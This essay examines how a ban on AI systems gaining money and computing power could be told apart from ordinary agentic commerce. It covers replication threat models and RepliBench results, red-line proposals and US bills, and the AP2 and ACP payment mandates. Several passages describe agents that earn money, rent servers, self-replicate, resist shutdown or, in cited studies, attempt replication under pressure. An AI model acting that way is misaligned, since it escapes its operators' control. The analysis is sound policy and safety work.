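# Banning AI resource acquisition while letting AI agents trade

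## AI agents that buy and sell, and the fear of AI systems that gather resources

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, ordering or paying, to pursue a goal someone gave it. Payment firms, retailers and AI companies are building agents that shop, pay and, in a few cases, run a store for the people who deploy them, which the industry calls agentic commerce. Meanwhile, researchers who study how people could lose control of AI treat a system's ability to gain money and computing power as a danger sign, and some proposals for restricting AI would forbid systems from gaining them on their own. Because buying and selling are ordinary ways to gain resources, such a ban needs a way to distinguish the acquisition it forbids from the trade it allows.

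Suppose two AI agents each rent an hour on a cloud server. A retail company runs the first and has told it to process a month of sales records. The company's own machines are busy, so the agent rents the hour and charges it to the company's account. The second agent does small programming jobs online and keeps the proceeds in an account it can spend from. It buys its hour because the rental on the server it runs on is about to expire. The cloud provider receives the same order at the same price from both.

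Most people who favor a ban would presumably want it to cover the freelancing agent but not the retailer's. The order itself does little to distinguish the two. The difference must lie in who wanted the hour, whose money paid for it, what it was for, or what would have happened if somebody had tried to stop the whole thing. Small changes to the story make even these differences less clear. The retailer's agent might itself run on the rented server, so that its purchase also keeps it running until the sales records are done. Or a student might have launched the freelancing agent, told it to earn enough to cover its costs, and arranged to collect whatever is left each month. It then works for the student much as the other agent works for the retailer.

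The operator of an agent is the person or company that deploys it and for whom it acts, which here means the retailer and arguably the student. Resources are money, computing power, accounts, goods and influence. Resource acquisition means an AI system gaining any of these, for itself or for anyone else. Both rented hours therefore count, as does every successful purchase by a shopping agent.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents typically depend on computing and tools that a human operator provides, which limits how long they can run. They contrast these with agents that fund their own operation from what they earn. The freelancing agent is a step toward agents of that kind.

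### Why safety researchers worry about acquisition

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the worry an early and influential form. They worked with METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and that previously went by the name ARC Evals. Their term was "autonomous replication and adaptation", and they meant a system that can do four things by itself:

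- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognize when a strategy is failing and try another.

These abilities reinforce one another. An agent with money can rent a machine and run a copy of itself there, and the copy can earn more money. An agent that cannot earn will stop when its money runs out, and one that can earn but cannot install itself elsewhere stays on a server that somebody can switch off. Kinniment and colleagues asked what a system with all these abilities might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money on becoming more numerous or faster, or on training better successors. They could also do harm through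 fairly low-tech means such as ransomware or paying people to commit crimes.

The list begins with freelance work, which is legal and which the retailer would readily hire someone to do. The worry is about what the income leads to.

The fear is that gathering resources leads to an AI system that nobody can easily turn off. An operator can halt an ordinary agent by closing an account or a server. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that once an agent has spread by itself, there is no single point at which to contain it, and defenders must disable every copy. A surviving copy with money could rent servers to replace the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also argues that copies that make money more efficiently, or better evade detection, will crowd out the others. This kind of selection requires copies to differ and pass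 on their differences. Copies of one fixed model differ only in the instructions, notes and tools they have picked up, so selection would probably be weak until the copies could also alter themselves.

Other groups have described much the same threat. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) lists METR's version alongside OpenAI's, called "model autonomy", and Google DeepMind's, called "self-proliferation". Resource acquisition is among the main abilities in these threat models, along with self-replication and self-improvement.

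In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues gave agents built on GPT-4 and Claude twelve tasks, all of which they thought easier than replicating in the wild. The tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet to send and receive payments and installing a small open model on a server rented from Amazon. The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve. For most tasks the testers also had to supply accounts, because the agents often failed to open their own with email providers and similar services, which is a reason to count accounts as resources. Agents had improved by 2025. Air and colleagues describe RepliBench, a test suite by Black and colleagues that covers obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, deploying them on new computers, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed ten attempts at each task, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. RepliBench scored these abilities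 separately and did not test the whole sequence.

Air and colleagues reported in May 2026 that current models, including some that anyone can download, could break into vulnerable test servers and leave working copies there without human help. Their agents took computing power without buying anything, so a rule about trade would not have covered them, and ordinary computer-crime law already covers break-ins. A ban on acquisition would add coverage of agents that earn money lawfully and pay their bills. These agents may draw less attention, because the owner of a hacked server wants it back, while a cloud provider has no particular reason to evict a customer who pays on time.

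All of these tests measure what a system can do if it tries, not whether it would try. Air and colleagues did not test the second question in their own experiment, though they cite earlier work in which over half of the language models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. The threat does not depend entirely on whether a system would try on its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work on cryptocurrency and AI, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that no one can shut down and that may also hold cryptocurrency wallets. The survey considers both a service agent that escapes and replicates and an agent that a person deliberately deploys to persist. The student in the example could therefore create such an agent without the AI misbehaving.

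AI companies have given replication less weight in their own safety policies. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer delays a release. The test results were rising over the same period. Anyone who wants a legal ban can fairly argue that the voluntary policies no longer guard against replication, though the companies' decisions are also some evidence that people close to the systems rank other dangers higher.

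### Agentic commerce in late 2026

The firms building AI agents for commerce are among the largest in technology, retail and payments. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), in November 2026 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT wallet to route agents' purchases through retailers' checkouts, and Google began rolling out its own checkout in Canada through its AI search mode and its Gemini assistant. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, while Amazon has blocked one of Meta's agents from its store. Visa and Mastercard have both adopted an agentic commerce program for Anthropic's Claude, according to a September headline in EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics*. Startups are also selling tools to the agents' builders. Four of them raised $515 million in 2026 for internet services made for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to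 Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). Several firms have written payment protocols, which record what a person allowed an agent to buy, and a few have let AI models try to run a shop.

Much of the trading by AI agents is less autonomous than it sounds. Stores' own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky, guide a customer to a product, and the customer approves the purchase. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*, a summary of research by a fraud-prevention company, contrasts them with assistants that work across stores and may pay on the customer's behalf. The retailer's agent that rents an hour of computing resembles these cross-store assistants, which would need the closest scrutiny under a ban on resource acquisition.

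AI agents still make few payments. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Michael Miebach, said that the market was in its "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant, though volumes were rising from week to week, The Paypers reported. Devin Corr, the company's head of investor relations, told a UBS conference after November's trading that purchases by agents were at an early stage and not yet material, and that merchants could still block an agent before it reached their website, according to MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind*. Mastercard charges fees for services that these payments use, so it has reason to talk the business up, and its caution therefore deserves some trust.

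Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, found that only about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to make a purchase for them, its researcher Caila Schwartz said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Most were looking for ideas, prices and coupon codes. *Salesforce* (2026), in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, gives more results from the company's survey of over 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. About 31% had tried a personal agent, and 19% of those users, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had let it act at the payment stage. Among users of personal agents, 36% had set up a separate credit card for the agent alone, and only 9% gave it unlimited access to their financial details.

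Most of the large figures in the press measure AI's influence on shopping or the traffic it sends to retailers, not purchases completed by agents. Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week around Black Friday, about a fifth of the total. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) described these as sales that AI agents "could account for", but an influenced sale may be one in which a person asked a chatbot about headphones and then bought them in the usual way. Adobe measured a 91% rise in AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday by counting clicks on links, as CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026) explains. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe's report gave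 no share of visits or revenue for AI sources, so we can't tell how large that traffic was before the rise. Ahead of its October 2026 report, the site State of AI wrote that no major retailer had yet published its sales completed by agents from start to finish.

Forecasts are loose in the same way. *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), from the research firm EMARKETER, forecasts that AI-driven commerce in the United States will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion by 2030. Canaves (2026), in *US Ecommerce 2026*, puts this at 3.2% of online retail in 2026 and 15.8% in 2030. According to EMARKETER's notes, "AI-driven" includes purchases that began with a chatbot's link and purchases made during a session with a store's own assistant. EMARKETER's *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales* expects the stores' tools to bring in most of the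 money into 2030. Consultancies give higher figures. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) projects $300 billion to $500 billion for American agentic commerce by 2030, and McKinsey, as reported by The Paypers, projects up to $1 trillion in American retail revenue. The forecasts differ by a factor of three, without accounting for how many of the purchases an agent would complete.

One published series would settle how much agents buy today if it were right, but its units are inconsistent. Digiday, citing EMARKETER, put American online sales "completed through end-to-end agentic commerce" at $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion by 2030. On these figures, sales would grow by about 11% a year until 2028 and then more than a thousandfold in two years. Two more years of 11% growth would bring them to $2.17 billion, so at least one figure has the wrong unit.

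The slip is probably in the earlier years. According to its notes, a November 2026 EMARKETER forecast, apparently the one Digiday used, counts everything Americans order online, however they pay, in a hypothetical scenario where agents carry out the whole purchase and today's barriers of trust and standards ease. On that reading, the series runs from $1.44 trillion to $2.17 trillion. This fits the size of the market, since if $50 billion is about 3.2% of American online retail, the total is a little over $1.5 trillion. It also fits Lamb's *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, which puts American online sales in the scenario nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030, and a February chart from EMARKETER, *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026). The $1.44 billion figure is therefore very likely not a measurement of what agents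 buy in 2026.

### What a rule could look at

A ban on AI resource acquisition written now would disrupt little existing trade, since agents complete few purchases and people approve most of them. By 2030, it might disrupt a great deal. Avoiding that would require a reliable way to distinguish an AI system that gathers resources in the way safety researchers fear from an agent that shops, pays or sells for its operator. Five concepts might provide one.

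Permission is the most natural test, since somebody at the retailer allowed its agent to spend the company's money. But the student may have allowed the freelancing agent to spend, too. Custody means practical control of the funds. For cryptocurrency, that is control of the key that signs payments, so a rule could depend on whether the agent can use that key. Ownership depends on whose money it legally is, regardless of who controls it. A rule about self-funding would cover an agent that uses its own earnings to pay for the computing and services it runs on. The last test is whether an identified person can halt the agent, revoke its credentials and freeze its funds. The retailer can presumably do all three. Whether the student can depends on how the student set the agent up, which the cloud provider cannot tell from its billing records.

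## What proposed bans say about AI systems gaining money and power

Many proposals for restricting AI set red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do or be used for. Of three well-known lists of red lines published since 2024, only one has a clause about AI systems gaining power, and none has a clause about money. Members of the US Congress introduced two bills on dangerous AI in September 2026, and their sponsors' summaries do not mention money either. Most of what people call a ban on resource acquisition is therefore inferred from bans on something else, usually self-replication.

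An online T-shirt shop can illustrate what each proposed ban would do. In this example, an AI agent chooses the designs, sets prices, pays the printer and answers customers, and the profit goes to the person who set it up.

### The clause against "unduly" gaining power

The clause on power comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), often called the Beijing statement. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere discuss catastrophic risks. The non-binding statement calls for governments to adopt five red lines. The one headed "Power Seeking" reads: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." The other four cover self-replication and self-improvement, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deceiving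 designers or regulators about any of these.

The clause's scope depends almost entirely on the word "unduly". Without that word, the clause would forbid any agent from running a successful business, since a shop with more money can do more. But somebody then has to decide how much power is due to a T-shirt shop, and the statement gives no standard for deciding. Few people would object to an agent's shop that makes a profit of $200 a month, but many would object if the agent opened fifty more shops and began paying for political advertisements. The clause gives a regulator little help with the cases in between.

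The word "its" is also ambiguous. An agent that decides how to spend the shop's budget has more influence over suppliers when the budget is larger, although one could argue that the agent's own power never grows because the profit belongs to the owner.

The clause on power also differs from its neighbors because it covers the actions a system takes, whereas the clause on replication covers what a system is "able to" do. A developer could therefore comply with the power clause by building a system that could gather power but reliably does not. Tests of ability such as RepliBench would not show whether a system had violated this clause.

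*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses the clause as its example of a red line that is hard to define. It asks whether a persuasive answer to a question would count, and what to do about a system that gathers computing power or faster access to information for a user's harmless goal. The retailer's agent that rents an hour on a cloud server is one such system. The article suggests replacing the phrase with something like an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", or adding a list of special cases.

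The replacement is easier to test, because an evaluator can compare what the agent could do before and after the action, but it gives some odd results. The rented hour passes because the extra capability disappears when the hour ends. The T-shirt shop may fail if it keeps its profit as working capital, because it can then buy more stock and hire designers, but it may pass if the owner withdraws the profit each month. "Substantially" concerns only the size of a gain, whereas "unduly" also concerns whether the gain is justified. A list of special cases could exempt ordinary shops, but then most results would depend on the list rather than the general rule.

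The article's general method is to identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behavior, then use case studies to narrow the gray area between them. That gray area may be small for replication, but for resource acquisition it includes most commerce.

### Copying without "explicit human authorization"

All three lists include a line against self-replication, and they word it differently:

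- IDAIS wants no system to be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it counts the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
- The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and eight other members of a Forum council, has the line that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves".
- The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched in September 2025 with two partner organizations, gives as an example a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

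The differences matter if the T-shirt shop gets busy and the agent starts a second instance of the same model to handle complaints. On a plain reading, that instance is a copy. An owner who wrote "start extra agents if you need them" on the first day has arguably given explicit authorization, which would satisfy the Global Call. IDAIS also requires human assistance, so the owner would presumably have to take some part in making the copy. "Autonomously" could mean either without instruction or without help. Read strictly, IDAIS would cover many ordinary business systems in which one agent hands work to others, though its drafters were probably thinking of copies that escape onto other people's machines.

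The Forum's article separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviors, which are things a system must not do even when a person asks for them. The OECD site's article takes the same view. If power-seeking is a forbidden behavior in this sense, the owner's instruction to make as much money as possible would not excuse the agent. But the replication lines of IDAIS and the Global Call make an exception for this kind of human approval. A rule on acquisition that copied their wording would allow nearly all agentic commerce, as well as the student's freelancing agent.

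The Forum's list has nine examples, and none concerns money, resources or power. Russell and his co-writers say that including a line does not mean they advocate making it law. They do not explain why acquisition is absent, but their three tests of a good red line suggest a reason. The prohibited behavior should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be an obvious and severe harm, and the line should hold across contexts and countries. A ban on AI systems earning money would meet all three tests poorly, especially the second, because earning money is harmless in most settings. Under the Forum's list, the T-shirt shop could trade freely as long as it told customers they were dealing with an AI, kept their private information to itself, and stayed out of other people's computers.

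More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations signed the Global Call, which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call contains no specific red line, and its organizers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any. They credit the replication example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, apparently the Beijing statement, but they left that statement's clause on power out of their examples. They may have omitted it to attract more signatories. On the forum LessWrong, the organizers said they had kept the word "extinction" out of the call because it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. They would have found it even harder to win support for a clause that might cover running a shop.

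The "termination principle", another of the call's examples, comes closer to what safety researchers fear about agents with money. It would prohibit developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". It allows the T-shirt shop, however much it earns, as long as the owner can switch the agent off. One reader on the forum objected that this principle and the replication line could cover evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions, and control systems designed never to turn off. Another replied that somebody can stop practically any system running today with a few commands or by cutting the power. That reply is persuasive for a program on its owner's server but weaker for an agent that can pay for a server its owner doesn't know about.

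A third reader worried that a person who rubber-stamps an AI's decisions would satisfy the rule against self-improvement without slowing anything down. The same reader suggested restricting dangerous ability directly by drawing a red line on a benchmark of long tasks, such as running a small business. Under that approach, success at running the T-shirt shop would be evidence that the model was too capable, even if the owner approved every sale.

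### Turning approval into something an inspector can check

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) address the worry about rubber-stamping in more detail in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They start from IDAIS's rule against self-improvement and point out that nobody has set criteria for "meaningful human approval". After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they propose thresholds and safeguards for companies whose agents do AI research.

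They ask when approval becomes hard to give and what people would need to know to give it, but they do not define approval. Their first threshold is the point at which agents "automate most internal research and engineering". They say a company has reached it when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Signs that the point is near include how much code agents write on their own and whether they can finish work that takes a researcher weeks.

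By then, staff should understand how the company trains and tests its systems, and should not let AI judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. The company should also have tools to detect when an agent uses large amounts of computing power in unintended ways, and a plan to restrict the agent or shut it down. An inspector could check for all of this instead of relying on a signed form, which would not prove that any of it was in place.

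The second threshold concerns agents that can rapidly reach catastrophic abilities "with little compute and little human assistance", and Clymer and colleagues also define the vague words here. "Rapidly" means, for example, within a year. "Little compute" means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, and "little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. But they give no figure for how much misuse of computing power is "egregious". They also describe the thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action, so a legislature could not simply copy them into a statute.

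Still, the method would also work for trade, probably more easily, because payments leave records. A rule for the T-shirt shop could depend on whether the owner knows what the agent bought last month, and whether anyone would notice a purchase unrelated to shirts. An owner who approved the venture in January and never looked at it again would have a weak claim to have approved a server the agent rented in June. The rule would still need numerical limits, such as how much the agent may hold, and these would have to differ between a T-shirt shop and Walmart.

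### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban building or deploying a system that outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold that today's leading models exceed, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department.

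The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks to the abilities the new agency would require to be removed. Neither list includes gaining money, accounts or computing power.

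"Disempowerment" comes nearest to covering the acquisition of money and power, but it also describes an ability. Whether a model counted as superintelligence would therefore depend on its capabilities, regardless of how much money it had made. A small model could run the T-shirt shop without its developer needing a charter, but the developer of a leading model would need federal approval, however much the shop earned.

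The sponsors narrowed the definition during September. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. The release at the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. A model that could run a shop and do many other tasks would have been closer to meeting the earlier definition.

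Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to do business. Such severe penalties are a reason to avoid words like "unduly", since American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't clearly define what is illegal. The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

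The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, to publish guidance on managing AI agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the guidance would cover how organizations can list the agents on their systems, verify who built and runs each one, monitor them, and revoke their access at any time. The bill does not prohibit agents from doing anything. Common Dreams calls the guidelines voluntary, though federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

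This bill treats the T-shirt shop only as an agent that its owner should be able to identify and stop. Commerce comes up mainly in a comment from a supporter, GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names and praised the bill because agents increasingly transact on people's behalf. Another supporter, Infoblox, which sells domain name system services, welcomed standards that build on that system. The guidance would help a retailer find a stray agent on its own network. It would help much less with the freelancing agent, which runs on a rented server, unless cloud providers inventoried their customers' software.

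### How much of the ban is inference

The only explicit text against acquisition is therefore one sentence in the Beijing statement. The argument that the other proposals imply a wider ban depends on the link Kinniment and colleagues drew between earning and copying. Clymer and colleagues describe a sequence in which an agent gets its software onto the internet, acquires resources, and keeps improving itself. The proposed bans on replication and self-improvement forbid the first and last steps, and rules on cyberattacks cover some of the ways an agent might steal resources in the second.

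The replication lines and the termination principle do not address lawful earning. An agent that never copies or improves itself, and pays monthly for the one server it runs on, crosses none of the replication lines, however much money it saves. The termination principle would cover it only if nobody could switch it off. Anyone who wants to forbid such an agent has to write a new rule, and the qualifiers in existing proposals are a poor guide. "Unduly" leaves the decision to whoever enforces the rule, and "without explicit human authorization" would let the person running the agent approve everything in advance. Some US state bills avoid both phrases by barring AI systems from owning property, so what matters is who legally owns the money.

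## Permission: how payment protocols record what a person allowed an agent to buy

The proposed red lines are vague about what counts as "explicit human authorization." Payment companies have had to make it precise, because a shop that gets an order from an AI agent wants proof that somebody allowed it. They use a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a person allowed an agent to buy or pay. If a ban on resource acquisition exempted everything a person had permitted, an inspector could ask to see the mandate.

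A person gives an agent permission by allowing it, in advance, to make one purchase or any purchase of a certain kind. Supervision means following what the agent does and being able to step in. People often permit payments they never supervise. Someone who sets up automatic payment of an electricity bill has permitted every later payment and may go years without checking one. Abhijeet Ramesh, a Visa vice president who heads product development in Asia-Pacific, told Mynavi News (2026) that people have little objection to letting agents pay such bills, because the service stops if they forget to pay.

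### How Google's protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to its introduction, online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. When an agent places the order, the shop can't tell whether the customer authorized the order, whether it matches what the customer wanted, or who is responsible for a mistake.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

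- The shopping agent finds products, puts together the order and carries out the purchase.
- The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a banking app, that shows customers what they are about to allow and obtains their consent.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the payment details and releases them only for purchases the agent may make.
- The merchant sets the price, fills the order, and checks that the agent may buy those items.
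- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment and checks that the payment details it receives are for that order.

One company may fill several or all of these roles. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker because a language model, whose output is unpredictable, handles its messages. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and all checks must run in ordinary code that gives the same result every time.

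AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check it. Either kind can be open or closed. A closed mandate is for one finished order, such as a particular pair of shoes at a particular price. An open mandate lists conditions that a later order has to meet.

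A customer who is present sees the finished order on the trusted surface and signs a pair of closed mandates by approving it with a fingerprint or a similar check. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout could often be used instead. A customer who wants to leave before the agent has found an order signs open mandates. When the agent later finds an order that fits them, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents both versions together so that the merchant and the credential provider can compare them.

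The 2025 version used different names for these records. An intent mandate held the customer's conditions, a cart mandate held the merchant's offer, and a payment mandate accompanied them. The intent mandate had a setting that let the agent buy without further approval once an order met the conditions, according to docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.2.0*, the documentation of a programming library that keeps the old names. The open checkout mandate now serves that purpose. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for signing in without passwords, and two of the alliance's working groups are continuing the specification.

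AP2 is still more a plan than a working payment system. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its sample programs imitate payment companies rather than connect to them, and the protocol will become critical "in the near future", when people delegate purchases to their agents. Shops that sell through Google's AI search mode and Gemini use another standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which includes AP2 as an optional extension that is activated only when both the shop and the shopping platform support it.

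### A pair of sneakers, bought while the customer is away

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* uses the running example of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, that cost $199. Suppose the customer who wants them is about to board a plane.

The agent writes down what it thinks she wants and sends the text to the trusted surface, which displays it. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both name the agent's public key, which anyone can use to check a signature that the agent made with its matching private key. A thief who copied the mandates could therefore not use them without the private key. She then boards her flight. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains the payment half of the same example, and together the two mandates set these limits:

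| Limit | Where it stands | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of this particular sneaker | Open checkout mandate | The shop |
| Only this shop may sell it | Open checkout mandate | The shop |
| Only this shop may receive the money | Open payment mandate | The credential provider and, if it takes part, the card network |
| No more than $200 | Open payment mandate | The credential provider and, if it takes part, the card network |
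| Payment only for an order under the linked checkout mandate | Open payment mandate | The credential provider and the payment processor |
| Only the agent with this key may use it, within one hour | Both | Whoever receives the mandate |

The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the resulting order. The agent then signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order. Each contains a hash of the order, a short code computed from the order's text that changes if the text does. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and, if the price and payee fit, releases a token that stands in for the card details. The agent passes the token to the shop with the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the order is the one it signed and that it fits the customer's list, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.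 The processor then issues a receipt for the payment, and the shop issues one for the order.

Under the protocol, a shop that can't tell whether an order meets a condition can reject the mandate and bring the customer back to approve the final order herself. A condition that the shop or the credential provider doesn't recognize counts as failed. Some of the definitions are still rough. The documentation defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50.

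Requests are often less exact than an order for size 9 sneakers. The documentation also gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 defines only two limits for checkout mandates, a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable items, so the agent would have to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of particular tickets. The specification doesn't cover how the agent does this. The customer therefore signs the agent's interpretation of her request, and she may approve tickets she doesn't want if she doesn't read it carefully.

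The customer may not have signed the mandate herself. AP2 allows customers to sign with a digital credential they hold, such as one linked to their bank card. It also allows the company that provides the agent to obtain the customer's consent on its own screen and then sign with the company's key. The sneaker mandates appear to be of this second kind, since the signing key has the label "agent-provider-key-1". Such a mandate proves that the company vouches for the customer's consent. The company has to keep that key out of the agent's reach, and the shop has to trust that it has done so.

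Now suppose blue sneakers arrive. The customer complains to her card company, which can ask for the mandates and receipts, recompute the hash, and compare the order with the complaint. If the signed order was for gold sneakers, the shop sent the wrong pair. If the agent had written "blue" and the customer approved it without noticing, the same records would support the shop. AP2 supplies evidence but doesn't settle who pays or how long companies must keep the records.

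An inspector trying to enforce a ban with these records would have trouble collecting them. To protect privacy, the agent shows each company only the conditions that company needs to check. The shop keeps the checkout mandate and the credential provider keeps the payment mandate. AP2 doesn't yet have an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate, though the specification says one would be useful.

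### The protocol from Stripe and OpenAI

OpenAI and the online payment processor Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. OpenAI presented it as an open standard that let people go from a chat to a finished purchase in a few taps, while sellers kept control of their payments and customer relationships. Stripe released it together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT.

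At launch, this protocol wouldn't have let the sneaker customer leave the purchase to ChatGPT and board her plane. Fortune (2025) reported that users had to agree explicitly to each step before ChatGPT took any action. She would have chosen the sneakers in the chat, picked a card and confirmed. The protocol then put her payment details into an encrypted token, so the shop could collect the money without ChatGPT sharing the card number. Stripe's token worked for one shop and one cart total, so the payment processor could refuse a charge for more than $199 or from a different shop.

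AP2's open mandate sets out conditions that the shop and the credential provider can check when the customer is absent, whereas the ACP token contains the result of a decision she has just made. The best evidence that she made it is presumably whatever OpenAI stored when she tapped the button. Fortune expected that users might later authorize ChatGPT to buy from a prompt without checking back. The token alone would then no longer be enough to show what she had allowed, because it doesn't record why she wanted the sneakers or which alternatives she would have accepted.

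ACP's status is less clear than AP2's. Agents using ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's newest payment product, go through a shop's usual checkout with a token from the card network, so the shop doesn't need to have adopted ACP. Journal du Net's *OpenAI dévoile ChatGPT Wallet aux abonnés ChatGPT Pro américains* (2026) covers OpenAI's new handbook for merchants and names Stripe among the payment firms involved, but it doesn't mention ACP. OpenAI seems to have moved at least some of its purchases to ordinary checkouts, perhaps because too few shops had built the ACP integration. That is an inference from one product launch, and it doesn't show that OpenAI or Stripe has withdrawn ACP.

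### Approving every purchase or setting a cap

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for American subscribers to its Pro plan. The wallet works through OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called "dots". Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. The card network then creates a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) adds that every approval leaves a record of what the user allowed, and that banks and card networks still check each transaction.

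Visa's part of this system is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Ramesh told Mynavi News that users prove their identity once when they give an agent a card and again when they approve a purchase, such as one pair of shoes for $200. The agent can't spend more than the approved amount. Only that agent can use the token, so a thief couldn't use its number elsewhere. If the agent buys shoes in the wrong color, he said, Visa's existing rules for reversing card payments can apply. Visa also certifies participating agents, and shops can check with Visa whether an agent is certified.

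A network token is a stronger check on the agent than a record that somebody reads afterwards, because a payment outside the token's limits fails. But it covers less than a mandate. The token in Ramesh's example enforces the $200 limit, but he described shoes in the wrong color as a matter for a refund, which suggests the network doesn't check the goods.

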